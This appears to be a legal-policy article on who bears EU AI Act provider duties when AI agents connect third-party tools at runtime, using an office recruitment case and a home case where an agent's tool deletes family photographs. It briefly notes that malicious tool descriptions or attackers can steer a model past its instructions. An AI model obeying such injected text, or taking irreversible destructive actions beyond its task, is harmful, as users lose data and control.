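# Who Counts as the Developer When an AI Agent Assembles Itself from Third-Party Tools

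## How an agent comes to be built from parts nobody configured together

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools that act on other systems, for example to search a database, send an email or delete a file. Most software is put together and tested by one company before it reaches users, but agents often are not. One company trains the language model, a second writes the application around it, and any number of others supply the tools. Some agents now also find and connect tools through runtime assembly, which means that at least some of an agent's tools are chosen and connected while it is running rather than before release.

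The law assigns duties to people in named roles. The EU AI Act places duties on a "provider" and a "deployer", while product liability law, which determines who pays when a product causes harm, focuses on a "manufacturer". These terms fit best when a product's maker knew what the product was before it was put to use. When an agent assembles itself from parts whose makers don't know of each other, it is not obvious who the agent's maker is.

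### The parts and who makes them

An agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to produce more of it. The company that makes the model, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, is the model developer. The model can write out the name of a tool and its inputs in a fixed format, but other software has to carry out the action, such as sending an email.

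That other software is the host application. It runs the model, connects it to tools and carries out the calls. It also keeps the model's context, which is all the text the model has to work from at a given moment, including standing instructions, the user's request and the results so far. ChatGPT and Claude Desktop are host applications made by the companies that developed their models, but the host company and the model developer are often different firms. According to the documentation of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting AI applications to tools, the host controls which connections exist, enforces security and consent rules, and handles the user's authorisation decisions. The host is therefore the natural place to give a person the chance to refuse.

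A tool server is a program that offers functions an agent can call through a protocol such as MCP. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a specification of the inputs it accepts. A weather tool might take a city and return a forecast. Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server* lists more consequential uses, including sending emails, creating support tickets and deploying code. The tool maker can be a bank, a start-up or a hobbyist.

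A skill is simpler. It is a folder of files built around written instructions for a task. In GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), for example, a team adds a text file that gives Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, the team's standards for reviewing code. A plugin is a package that can hold both skills and the settings for tool servers. Under the format in GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026), the same plugin can work in several host applications. Smith (2026), in *MCP Servers Now Carry Their Own Playbooks*, reports that tool makers can now deliver instructions alongside their tools. A tool maker can therefore supply part of the text that steers the agent, as well as a function for it to call.

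Registries are catalogues where people can find tool servers, plugins or skills. The official MCP Registry, backed by Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and others, opened in preview in September 2025. Server makers publish what the Model Context Protocol (2025) announcement calls "self-reported information" there, and downstream marketplaces adapt it for their own users. The registry ties publishers' names to internet domains, which helps establish who published a tool but not whether it is any good. Its maintainers describe their moderation policy as permissive in Model Context Protocol guidance for operators of downstream catalogues. Those operators can add their own user ratings, download counts and security scans.

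### One run, step by step

Docker, best known for software that runs other programs in isolated containers, also offers tools for building agents. Its *MCP Catalog Tool* describes how an agent can search a catalogue of third-party servers, switch one on and use it within a single turn of conversation. Suppose a user asks such an agent to file meeting notes in Notion, a note-keeping service the agent isn't yet connected to.

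The user chose the goal and its wording. Well before that, whoever built the agent had given it access to the catalogue and written its standing instructions. Docker, in its sample instructions, tells the agent to be conservative and enable only the servers it needs. The model developer had also shaped, through training, how readily the model uses tools.

Next, the model chooses a search keyword, "notion", and the host returns the matching servers from the catalogue, each with its web address and a note on whether it requires a login. The catalogue's operator decides which servers the search can find. Here that operator is Docker, which sets the list anew with each release, and the agent's builder can narrow it with lists of allowed and blocked servers. Where a search covers many publishers, ranking matters too. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification*, which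 announces a common standard for such searches, states, "Whoever runs the discovery service controls the answer set."

The model then picks a server and calls a function that enables it. If the server requires a login, the user sees an authorisation page and can refuse. If it doesn't, the server is reachable as soon as the model enables it. So unless the host itself asks for confirmation, whether anyone gets a say in the connection can depend on whether the tool's maker chose to require a login.

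Once connected, the host requests the server's list of tools and copies their descriptions into the model's context. The tool maker's words are then part of the same text as the user's request, and the model has little else to go on in judging what a tool does. Anthropic's developer guide *Tool search tool* notes that common keywords in a description make a tool easier for the model to find. The advice is innocent, but the maker of a malicious tool can also use descriptions to influence the model. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires host software to treat a server's annotations about how its tools behave as untrusted unless the server itself is trusted, which is largely for the host company to decide.

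The model then selects a tool and fills in the inputs. The protocol's term for such tools, "model-controlled", is accurate. If the server offers one tool that creates a page and another that overwrites a page, the model can choose between them without a person deciding. Its choice depends on the developer's training of the model, the builder's instructions, the tool maker's descriptions and the user's phrasing.

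The host carries out the call. Under the Model Context Protocol, there "SHOULD" always be a human able to deny it. In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a strong recommendation and "MUST" marks a requirement, so in practice the host company decides whether the user sees a prompt. Some host companies pass that decision on to their customers. According to OpenAI's help pages, ChatGPT asks for confirmation depending on an app's permissions and the context of the action, but when a customer builds an agent in a company workspace, the builder sets when end users must approve.

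Finally, the host adds the result to the context, where it shapes the next step. If the call fails, the server returns an error message (for example, that a departure date must be in the future), and the model can correct the input and try again without involving a person. The server may request more information before it finishes. It may also change its list of tools, notify the host and send the new list, so the agent ends the task with different tools from those it started with. The tool maker chose to make that change, possibly without knowing that this agent existed.

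Nobody in this sequence sees the whole system before it acts. Docker knows which servers are in its catalogue but cannot know which of them a given agent will combine, or for what purpose. The tool maker does not know which model will be given the tool's description. The model developer does not know which tools the agent will use or what its task will be. The user knows the task best but may never learn that a new company has become involved.

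### Three degrees of assembly

Agents differ in how much of their assembly happens while they run. In the simplest arrangement, the builder fixes the list of tool servers before the agent starts, which Docker recommends when the set of servers will not change.

A long fixed list can look like runtime assembly. With Anthropic's tool search, the developer supplies up to 10,000 tool definitions, which stay out of the model's context until a search brings them in. This saves space and helps the model choose well. Anthropic puts the definitions from a typical set of five servers at about 55,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models process), and finds that models get worse at picking the right tool beyond 30 to 50 tools. The model runs the search, but it can only find tools the developer supplied. The developer could in principle have examined every tool, but examining every combination would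 be much harder, since 10,000 tools make almost 50 million pairs.

Even a short list of servers is less fixed than it looks, because the people who run the servers can change what they contain. Google, for example, offers companies a registry that can pin tools and their specifications, so that an agent keeps to a known version.

At the middle degree, the user adds connections, which Anthropic calls connectors in its Claude applications. Users can pick a connector from Anthropic's directory or add a custom one by entering its web address. In the directory, connectors labelled "Community" have passed automated checks, and those labelled "Verified" have gone through a higher level of review. Custom connectors can link to services that Anthropic has not verified. On plans for organisations, an Owner adds the connector first, and members then connect their own accounts.

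The user makes a real choice here, but the host company influences it. According to Anthropic, Claude recommends connectors in the chat when they seem relevant to the task, and every directory entry is automatically eligible. Host companies nonetheless place the responsibility elsewhere. Anthropic warns that a connector's developer can change its tools at any time and that Anthropic does not run third-party servers. OpenAI tells workspace administrators that they are responsible for verifying that a custom server is safe before they publish it. The French developer Mistral AI is the bluntest, stating in *Browsing the MCP Connectors directory* that the listed servers are not its products and that it is not responsible for them. These are the companies' own positions, and a court or regulator may disagree.

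In the last degree, the agent finds or writes its own tools. A single click can be all that separates this from a user adding the tools. GitHub's agent finder, released in June (GitHub, 2026), lets Copilot search a registry for whatever a task requires, but GitHub promises that it "doesn't silently connect anything". Microsoft, which owns GitHub, says the same product lets Copilot find and call the right tools while it runs. Both accounts can be true if a person approves the connection before Copilot calls the tool. Removing that approval would move the product up a degree with no other change to its design.

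With Docker's *Dynamic MCP*, an agent searches the catalogue and adds servers in the middle of a conversation, without that pause. Docker labels the feature experimental but switches it on by default. It also works inside other companies' host applications, including Claude Desktop and VS Code, so one company's application can gain runtime assembly through another company's feature. As safeguards, Docker itself builds, signs and maintains the servers in the catalogue, and runs them in isolated containers. The additions also last only for the session, so the system that did the work no longer exists in that form afterwards.

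The same page covers "code mode", in which the agent writes a small program that combines several tools. The gateway registers this program as a new tool, and the agent calls it. No separate person makes the new tool, because the agent writes it when it needs it. Docker does not yet consider code mode reliable enough for general use.

Private users have something similar in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent with its own registry, ClawHub. *ClawHub CLI*, a catalogue listing from Agent Skills, describes an installable skill that lets the agent install others when it needs "to fetch new skills on the fly".

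### An office and a home

The following two hypothetical cases illustrate the legal questions. Both involve the last degree of assembly, and in each, every part does roughly what its maker intended.

In the office example, a firm in the EU subscribes to a general assistant for drafting, scheduling and searching documents. The host company built the assistant on another developer's model and left on a default setting that lets it search a registry and connect the tools it finds. The firm never changed that setting. When a manager asks the assistant to fill a vacancy in the accounts department, it finds a CV-ranking tool from a small company abroad in the registry, connects it, passes it 140 applications and returns a ranked list. The manager invites the top five applicants to interview. The host company never sold a recruitment product, the firm never bought one, and the maker of the ranking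 tool has never heard of either company.

In the home example, a private user asks a personal agent on a home computer to free up some disk space. The agent finds and installs a file-tidying tool that a hobbyist wrote for folders of downloads. The tool treats files with the same name as duplicates, keeps the newest and permanently deletes the rest. This works fairly well for downloads, but the agent runs the tool on the whole disk, which includes photographs, and cameras reuse file names. The tool deletes fifteen years of family photographs because pictures taken years apart, such as one from 2011 and one from 2019, were both number 0412. The hobbyist's tool is crude but did what it was written to do, and the model's plan was reasonable given the description it had, so the loss came from combining them.

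### Duties before harm and payment after it

Regulators and injured people ask who the developer is for different reasons. Regulators want to know, before anything goes wrong, who must test, document and monitor the system, while injured people want to know who must compensate them.

For regulatory purposes, the AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. Civil liability law governs compensation, and its central figure is the manufacturer of the finished product, as distinct from the maker of a component.

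The party responsible for preventing harm may differ from the party that owes compensation afterwards. Duties that apply before harm work badly unless someone is named in advance, because if five companies each expect another to run a test, nobody runs it. Compensation depends less on naming someone in advance, since a court can find several parties liable after the harm. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) explains that in the United States, a person harmed by a product can claim against anyone in the supply chain, usually without having to prove carelessness. If a court sees the agent as a service instead, it asks whether someone, possibly the person or company that delegated the task, failed to take reasonable care. Gabison and Xian expect that once an agent starts selecting other agents for parts of the job, claims will more likely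 allege careless supervision than careless selection. An agent that selects its own tools seems to be a similar case.

The office example mostly concerns duties that apply before any harm occurs. An applicant whom the tool ranked 130th may never find out why, or that a tool was involved, and so may never sue anybody. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies agents that screen CVs and rank candidates as high-risk under the Act, which brings the Act's heaviest duties for AI systems. A general office assistant normally has far fewer. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which works on open standards for agents, gives almost the same example, in which connecting a document summariser to hiring records and asking it to rank applicants creates a different use case. It advises teams to review the classification whenever they change an agent's purpose or tools. This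 is sensible when a team makes the change, but in the office example no team did.

The EU's AI Act has no separate rules for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the Act's existing definitions of systems and models are sufficient to cover them, though it calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary". The Act's duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment apply from December 2027.

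In the home example, by contrast, hardly anyone had a duty under the Act to test this combination in advance. The owner of the photographs is not a deployer, because the use was personal, and the Act does not list tidying a disk as a high-risk use. That leaves a claim for the loss, which the hobbyist, the host company, the model developer or whoever runs the registry might have to answer.

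## What the EU AI Act says about who the provider is

Under the EU AI Act, most of the duties for a high-risk system fall on the provider. The provider has to manage the system's risks, document how it works, make human oversight possible and put the system through a conformity assessment (a check that it meets the Act's requirements) before anyone uses it. In the office example, nobody did any of this for the combination of assistant and CV-ranking tool that ranked 140 applicants. Once the duties for recruitment systems apply, such a combination will need a provider, but it is hard to say who that would be.

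*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and rewrote part of the rule on passing the provider's role to someone else, but it did not change the definitions of provider and deployer.

### Who starts out in which role

*Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions, treats anyone who develops a system and supplies it under their own name as a provider, whether or not they charge money. This includes supplying a system for one's own use, so a company that builds an agent for its own staff can be both provider and deployer.

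Most of the roles in the office example are clear under these definitions. The model developer is the provider of a general-purpose model and has a separate set of duties. The host company built the assistant on that model and sells it under its own name, so it is the provider of the assistant. The firm is the deployer because it uses the assistant under its own authority.

The maker of the CV-ranking tool is harder to classify. If the tool uses a trained model to score applicants, it is probably an AI system itself, and its whole purpose is a high-risk use. Being abroad does not exempt the maker, since the Act covers anyone who places a system on the EU market, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents*. In that case, the small company may have been the provider of a high-risk system all along. But if the tool only counts keywords according to fixed rules,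 it may not be an AI system, and then its maker would not be a provider. It is also unclear whether listing a tool in a worldwide registry counts as placing it on the EU market, which means supplying it there in the course of a commercial activity.

Even if the tool maker is a provider, its assessment would cover only the ranking tool, not an assistant that decided by itself to rank people, chose this tool and gave the results to a manager who had not asked for a ranking.

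Whether the assistant counts as high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the *provider* intends, as set out in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The host company described the assistant as a tool for drafting, scheduling and searching documents. The Act separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose, including use that may result from interaction with other AI systems. But foreseeable misuse does not by itself make an ordinary system high-risk.

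### Three ways to become the provider later

The European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the text in force since 27 July 2026, lists three ways a distributor, importer, deployer or "other third-party" can become the provider of a high-risk system.

Under Article 25(1)(a), a company becomes the provider if it puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The firm did not do this. The host company came a little closer, because the ranked list appeared inside its branded assistant, but showing the output of someone else's product is probably not the same as rebranding the product. Article 25(1)(a) is the only one of the three provisions that expressly allows the companies to allocate the duties differently by contract.

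Article 25(1)(b) covers anyone who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards. A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose the assessment covered. The provision does not apply if the general assistant was not originally high-risk.

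That leaves Article 25(1)(c), under which a company becomes the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. This fits the result in the office example well, since an assistant for drafting and scheduling ended up doing recruitment. But the provision applies only if somebody changed the purpose.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) presents a series of cases that show where this difficulty begins. Schnurr, a professor of information systems, wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. In the simplest case, a company licenses a general-purpose AI system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully written prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. Deciding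 to use the system for recruitment makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, even if it does not alter the underlying system.

In another case, the company licenses the same system as a general assistant for all its staff. People in the HR department still rank candidates by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some have it draw up systematic comparisons of candidates' skills and degrees. Here Schnurr finds the answer unclear. If a little help with reading CVs is enough to change the purpose, a great many ordinary employers will become providers without meaning to, which sits badly with a law that was supposed to reserve its heaviest duties for a limited set of uses. (CERRE's series had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an obvious interest in where regulators set this threshold, though Schnurr writes in a personal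 capacity.)

Then the provider adds agentic features, such as planning and the use of external tools. Once a company connects the system to its internal information systems, the agent may start contributing to a high-risk purpose that no one deployed it for. Schnurr concludes that Article 25(1)(c) is "not well-suited" to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. He asks the Commission to explain how to allocate responsibility between the provider of the agent and the organisation in whose environment it acts, but does not propose an answer himself.

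The office example is close to this agentic case, except that a manager did ask for help with a vacancy. One can argue that the firm changed the purpose through its manager, who gave the assistant a hiring task and acted on the ranking. A regulator would probably accept that argument if the manager had told the assistant to rank the applicants. But a request to fill a vacancy could equally have led to a draft job advertisement, and the assistant produced a ranking using a setting that the host company had switched on and the firm had never touched. The assistant cannot be the third party that changed the purpose, because only people and organisations can hold these roles. A regulator would therefore have to attribute the assistant's choice to one of the companies, and Article 25 contains no rule for doing that.

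### One provider replaces another

If a regulator decides that the firm changed the purpose, then under Article 25(2) the host company stops being the provider of "that specific AI system". The firm takes over all of the provider's duties for its own assistant, while the host company remains the provider of the assistant that its other customers use.

The host company must then cooperate closely with the firm. In June 2026, before the EU had formally adopted the Omnibus, Schnurr pointed out that nobody had settled how much help this meant. The amended article partly settles this. The host company must give the firm enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and give it targeted technical access, including for testing.

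This arrangement makes sense for a company that deliberately builds a recruiting tool on someone else's system, because it knows what it is building and can ask for the documents and delay the launch until it has them. The firm in the office example had no chance to do this. A provider has to finish its assessment before the system goes into service, but the firm would have become the provider sometime between the assistant connecting the tool and returning the list. It would also be responsible for a system whose workings it cannot see. The host company would no longer be the provider, even though it still decides which registries the assistant searches and whether the assistant asks before connecting anything.

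Splitting the work might make more sense in practice. The host company could test how the assistant chooses tools, and the firm could control what the assistant may do with job applications. Article 25(2) instead makes one company the provider and the other a former provider with a duty to help. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes systems with clear boundaries at deployment, fairly stable risks and clearly separated roles, and that these assumptions become "brittle" when the system is an agent. The handover rule seems to be a good example, because it works only if there is a recognisable moment when one company takes over from another.

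Quite possibly, neither company would notice that moment. According to Schnurr, the Act does not appear to require whoever modifies a system to tell the original provider. The original provider may also know little about what its customers do, particularly if many of them connect through an API, which lets software use the system directly. In the office example, the firm would not know that it had become a provider, and the host company would not know that it had stopped being one. The firm is entitled to the host's documentation but would have no reason to ask for it.

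A change of provider can also change which regulator supervises an AI system. Under the European Union's Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive supervision, with some exceptions, over systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model. National authorities supervise most others. If a model developer sells its own assistant and a customer then becomes the provider, supervision would presumably move from the AI Office to a national authority.

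### What a disclaimer is worth

The host company can avoid the duty to cooperate fairly easily, because Article 25(2) does not apply where the first provider "has clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. If the host had done so, the firm would have all of a provider's duties but no right under that paragraph to the documents it needs to meet them.

Under the exception, "this paragraph" does not apply, including the sentence that releases the first provider from its role. On a literal reading, a host company that uses the exception would therefore remain a provider, which is surely the opposite of what it wanted. Schnurr takes the exception to remove only the duty to cooperate. That is the more natural reading, since the exception ends by referring to that duty, but no court has confirmed it yet.

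A disclaimer may protect the host company much less when the question is whether its assistant was high-risk from the day it went on sale. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit or exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the intended purpose, in particular where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all of the provider's materials.

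A ban on recruitment in the host company's terms is almost useless if the company markets its assistant for hiring, but very useful if it does not. One hypothetical company advertises its assistant to "every team, from sales to HR", shows it shortlisting candidates in a demonstration video, and bans recruitment in clause 14 of its terms. Under the draft, that assistant is high-risk from the start, and the host company is its provider. Article 25(1)(c) does not apply, because it covers only systems that were not already high-risk. A second company has the same clause, but all its materials present the assistant as a tool for drafting, scheduling and document search, and rule out recruitment. Its assistant is probably not high-risk, and the exclusion probably also frees the company from having to help a customer who repurposes the assistant.

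Runtime assembly makes the careful company's position less secure. The European Commission ties foreseeability to the system's "functionalities and capabilities", and an assistant that can connect anything in a registry has, in a sense, the capabilities of the whole registry. If the registry contains CV-ranking tools, the host company could have found them with a simple search. Ruling out recruitment in the sales materials would look inconsistent if the assistant's own tool search offers recruitment tools. However, the draft mainly addresses how providers describe their systems, so a consistent written exclusion may be enough. Schnurr asks for guidance on whether a provider must back up such restrictions with technical safeguards, such as blocking certain tools.

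In the part of the draft on listed high-risk uses, the European Commission treats several AI systems as one for classification if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. It extends this principle to agents that work through linked actions. This closes off one easy defence, in which the host company says it supplied only a general assistant and the tool maker says it supplied only a scoring function that somebody else chose to use. Wesley Horion, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Guidelines support providers with ‘high-risk’ AI self-assessments*, welcomes this approach as a way to stop companies from artificially splitting a system into harmless-looking parts.

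But treating the combination as one system does not identify its provider. The rule for agents also applies only where the linked parts together serve an *intended* high-risk purpose. The intended purpose comes from a provider's documents, and nobody wrote any for the combined assistant and ranking tool. Horion takes the draft to mean that classification must reflect the system "as deployed", but the European Commission also expects the provider to assess the intended use before placing the system on the market. The combination that ranked the applicants did not exist when the host company put its assistant on sale.

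Under the draft, the system would still be high-risk even though the manager made the final choice of whom to interview, because human involvement does not change a system's purpose. The Act exempts systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people, and scoring applicants from their CVs very probably counts as profiling.

All of this comes from draft guidelines that the Commission published on 19 May 2026. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the consultation deadline was extended from 23 June to 23 July and that adoption was promised by the end of the year. No final version had appeared by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, the draft gives companies reason not to rely on one line in their terms of service.

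### Written agreements with unknown suppliers

The provider of a high-risk system usually depends on parts from other companies and needs information about those parts. Article 25(4) therefore requires a written agreement between the provider and any third party that supplies an AI system, a model, tools, services, components or processes for the high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms for some of these agreements.

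If the host company had set out to build a recruitment product, it could have negotiated such an agreement with the maker of the ranking tool. It would have asked what data the maker used, how accurate the scores are for different groups of applicants, and how much notice it would get of changes. But the assistant found the tool in a registry in the middle of a task, when the maker had never heard of the host company or the firm and there was no time to negotiate. A host company could instead connect only tools whose makers have already accepted a standard agreement. That would comply much better with Article 25(4), but it would give up some of the openness that makes runtime assembly attractive.

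A third party that makes tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence does not need a written agreement, unless it is supplying a general-purpose AI model. This exemption is understandable, since few hobbyists would publish their code if they had to negotiate with every company that used it. But the provider still needs to know just as much about the components. If the ranking tool were open source, whoever turned out to be the provider would have to establish how it behaves without any contractual help from its maker.

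Schnurr notes that Article 25(4) also fits awkwardly with the disclaimer in Article 25(2). Under Article 25(2), a company that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses does not have to help a new provider, but Article 25(4) contains no similar exception. If the firm becomes the provider of a recruitment system that includes the host company's assistant as a component, the host, as a supplier, might owe the firm much the same help that it had refused as a former provider. Schnurr regards the point as unresolved. It matters to the firm because Article 25(4) might be its only way to get the documents.

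### Agents that are high-risk from the start

The Act is somewhat easier to apply if the agent is sold for recruitment from the start. Suppose the host company markets a recruitment agent that finds some of its own tools, and the company accepts that it is the provider and carries out a conformity assessment. Later changes can then be compared with the assessed version. Each time the agent connects a new tool, the question is whether adding it counts as a substantial modification.

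Adding an external tool could well be a substantial modification. Schnurr lists adding external tools among the changes that can alter a system's risks. The paper also draws on the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, under which a change is substantial, roughly, if it takes a product outside the original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. The guide does not require companies to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect, but even a partial assessment is not feasible for an agent that connects several tools in a morning.

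The provider can avoid this by planning for changes. A change that it foresaw and assessed at the start is not a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after release, the Act also exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. A provider might, for example, assess its agent for use with any tool that extracts dates and qualifications from CVs, but exclude tools that score people. The treatment of planned changes is probably the closest the Act comes to a workable rule for runtime assembly.

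Schnurr points out that the provider can choose strategically how broadly to define the first conformity assessment, which affects who has to carry out later ones. If the definition is narrow, a customer whose agent connects an unexpected tool might become the new provider under Article 25(1)(b), provided the connection counts as the customer's act. If it is broad, the original provider keeps the role but has to show that it properly assessed tools it had never seen. Schnurr also suggests that regulators consider periodic reviews of whether many minor updates together amount to a substantial modification, but acknowledges that this would add to the compliance burden. None of this applies to the general office assistant, because it never had a conformity assessment against which to compare later changes.

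Assessing each part carefully may not be enough. Schnurr describes a hospital that uses four high-risk AI systems from four vendors, each of which has passed its own assessment and works acceptably alone. The first estimates a patient's risk of dying or suffering major complications after surgery. The second suggests anaesthetic doses during the operation, more cautiously for patients with a high risk score. The third monitors vital signs on the ward and uses the same score to set its alarm thresholds, which are looser for low-risk patients to limit false alarms. The fourth helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly on the basis of the third system's warnings.

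The first vendor then recalibrates its risk model on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But a given risk score now means something slightly different. The anaesthesia and monitoring systems may now receive scores outside the range their makers tested, and the ward alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed the alarm system. The risks of the combined system have therefore changed, even though probably none of its components has been substantially modified.

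Schnurr uses the case to ask where the modification is and who is responsible for it, and leaves both questions to the Commission's guidance. The hospital is, if anything, an easy version of the problem, because it knows which four systems it has, who makes them and how they connect. An agent that picks its own tools could produce the same kind of interaction between parts that no one has listed, possibly for only one session.

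### Private users and ordinary uses

The exclusion for personal use depends on what the person is doing. The owner of the lost photographs is not a deployer, but would be one when using the same agent to organise invoices for a small business. The host company has no matching exclusion and remains a provider even if it gives its agent to families for free.

For most agents, the provider's identity matters less in practice, because most of the Act's substantial duties apply only to high-risk systems. Other agents mainly face transparency duties. On its page about agents, the European Commission calls its thinking preliminary and says that transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026 to agents meant to interact with people or generate content. The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists duties for providers of systems that interact directly with people and for operators of systems that generate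 deepfakes. Providers of content-generating systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate duty to mark their systems' output.

Providers and deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the Omnibus removed the requirement to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. The Act's bans, such as the one on harmful manipulation, apply regardless of a system's risk class. The European Commission notes that complying with them may require safeguards in an agent's design. Its page does not cover who the provider is when an agent connects tools from several companies.

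### The timetable

The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The European Union attributes the delay mainly to a lack of technical standards and of national authorities ready to enforce the rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, standards bodies had published one of the harmonised standards, on quality management for AI providers, and were still working on the rest.

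The guidance that matters most for self-assembling agents is also still to come. In its draft on high-risk systems, the European Commission says it is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that will explain in more detail when someone else becomes the provider. Schnurr reports that the AI Office is also working on guidelines about substantial modification. These could settle several open questions, such as how much incidental use in recruitment changes a system's purpose. But guidelines cannot change Article 25, so if the Commission wants two companies to share the provider's role for one system, it will probably need the legislature to change the law.

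Some agents may avoid the high-risk rules for longer because of a European Union grace period. Companies can keep supplying a type of high-risk system without meeting the new requirements if it was lawfully on the market before a cut-off date and its design does not change significantly. The rule was evidently written for more conventional products. If an agent's design has always allowed it to connect new tools, its maker can argue that connecting another one does not change the design, no matter how much the agent has changed.

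## The case that the company offering the agent is its provider

Article 25 depends on somebody changing an assistant's purpose, and in the office example it is hard to say that anybody did. The test could instead be who made the change possible. The host company built an assistant that can connect to unexamined tools, switched that ability on by default and sold the assistant under its own name. On this view, that ability is a product feature like any other, and the host company is the provider of whatever the assistant becomes.

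### The argument from design choice

The host company could have fixed the list of tools before release, limited the search to tools it had tested, or made the agent ask a person before connecting to anything. It chose to let the agent use unknown tools, presumably because an agent that can do almost anything is easier to sell than one that can do only a few things. Since the company benefits from that choice, it cannot easily claim that someone else is responsible for the consequences.

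The host company is also well placed to prevent problems, because its software ran the search, made the connection and sent the 140 applications. The company could protect every customer at once by adding one check. Without that check, each customer has to find the setting and work out what it does.

There may also be nobody else to hold responsible under the Act. Nannini and colleagues point out that the Act's categories almost entirely exclude companies whose tools an agent finds while running, because those companies provide neither a general-purpose model nor an AI system. The maker of the CV-ranking tool may be an exception, but it never saw the assistant.

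Supporters of this view can argue that it needs no new law. According to the AAIF, the Act covers the assembled system as well as the model, so a company that builds on a compliant model can still have duties. The Irish law firm Arthur Cox omits the word "intended" when it summarizes the draft guidelines' rule on agents' linked actions. Under that reading, the office assistant would become high-risk as soon as it ranked applicants. The European Commission's wording includes "intended", so the host company can reply that it never intended the assistant to rank applicants.

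A company offering an agent cannot settle who the agent's provider is through its terms of service. Since November, xAI's Grok Bot has been able to make phone calls for users in the United States, under terms that make the user the "caller of record" and solely responsible. In the EU, the AI Act governs the responsibilities that such terms allocate, according to *KI-Agenten und KI-Verordnung*, a post on the German legal blog Digitalisierung & Recht. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the EU's new product liability rules will also make a company that sells an agent under its own name liable without fault for harm to people, though not for lost money.

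### The inventory and the twelve steps

Nannini and colleagues give the fullest account of what an agent's provider has to do. They mostly take the provider's identity as given, though they concede in a footnote that when different companies supply the model, the software around it and the configuration, each may need to check whether it has become a provider. Their method still shows what the company offering the agent would have to do if it were the provider, and so whether it could comply.

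The method starts with the agent's effects on the outside world. An agent that summarises meeting notes and one that screens CVs may run on identical software, but the first is subject only to transparency duties, while the second is subject to all the duties for high-risk systems. The provider therefore lists every external action the agent can take, all the data it can read or create, every system it connects to and everyone whose rights it can affect.

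The provider also checks whether each tool processes personal data, works with a connected device, publishes or moderates content on a platform, or operates in a regulated sector. Each of these makes another body of EU law apply. For example, the CV-ranking tool processes personal data, so the EU's data protection rules apply to it whatever its status under the AI Act.

The inventory is part of a sequence of twelve steps, which the paper numbers from 0 to 11:

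| Step | What the provider does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Decides whether the product is an AI system, and how many systems it contains |
| 1 | Finds out who has the duties for the underlying model, and obtains its documentation |
| 2 | Classifies the system as high-risk or not, and records the reasons |
| 3 | Sets up quality management that covers behaviour after release |
| 4 | Manages risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and decides which actions need human approval |
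| 5 | Governs the data used in training and testing, and the data the agent generates in use |
| 6 | Builds in logging, transparency and human oversight |
| 7 | Limits the agent's privileges outside the model |
| 8 | Checks whether the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products, applies |
| 9 | Completes the inventory and works out which other laws it triggers |
| 10 | Carries out the conformity assessment, if the system is high-risk |
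| 11 | Monitors the agent after release and looks for drift in its behaviour |

The order of the steps is a little odd, because the classification at step 2 depends on the inventory at step 9. A shorter summary by one of the co-authors gives better advice for agents that assemble themselves: "Inventory first, classify second." A host company that classified its assistant before checking which tools the assistant could reach would probably get the classification wrong.

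### Limits outside the model

A provider can tell a model in its standing instructions not to delete files, but Nannini and colleagues do not count this as a security control, because the model may fail to follow the instruction or an attacker may cause it to do so. The limit has to be in the software through which the model acts. An agent that summarises email should get a connection that can read the inbox but has no function for sending or deleting anything, so the agent cannot do either, whatever the model outputs.

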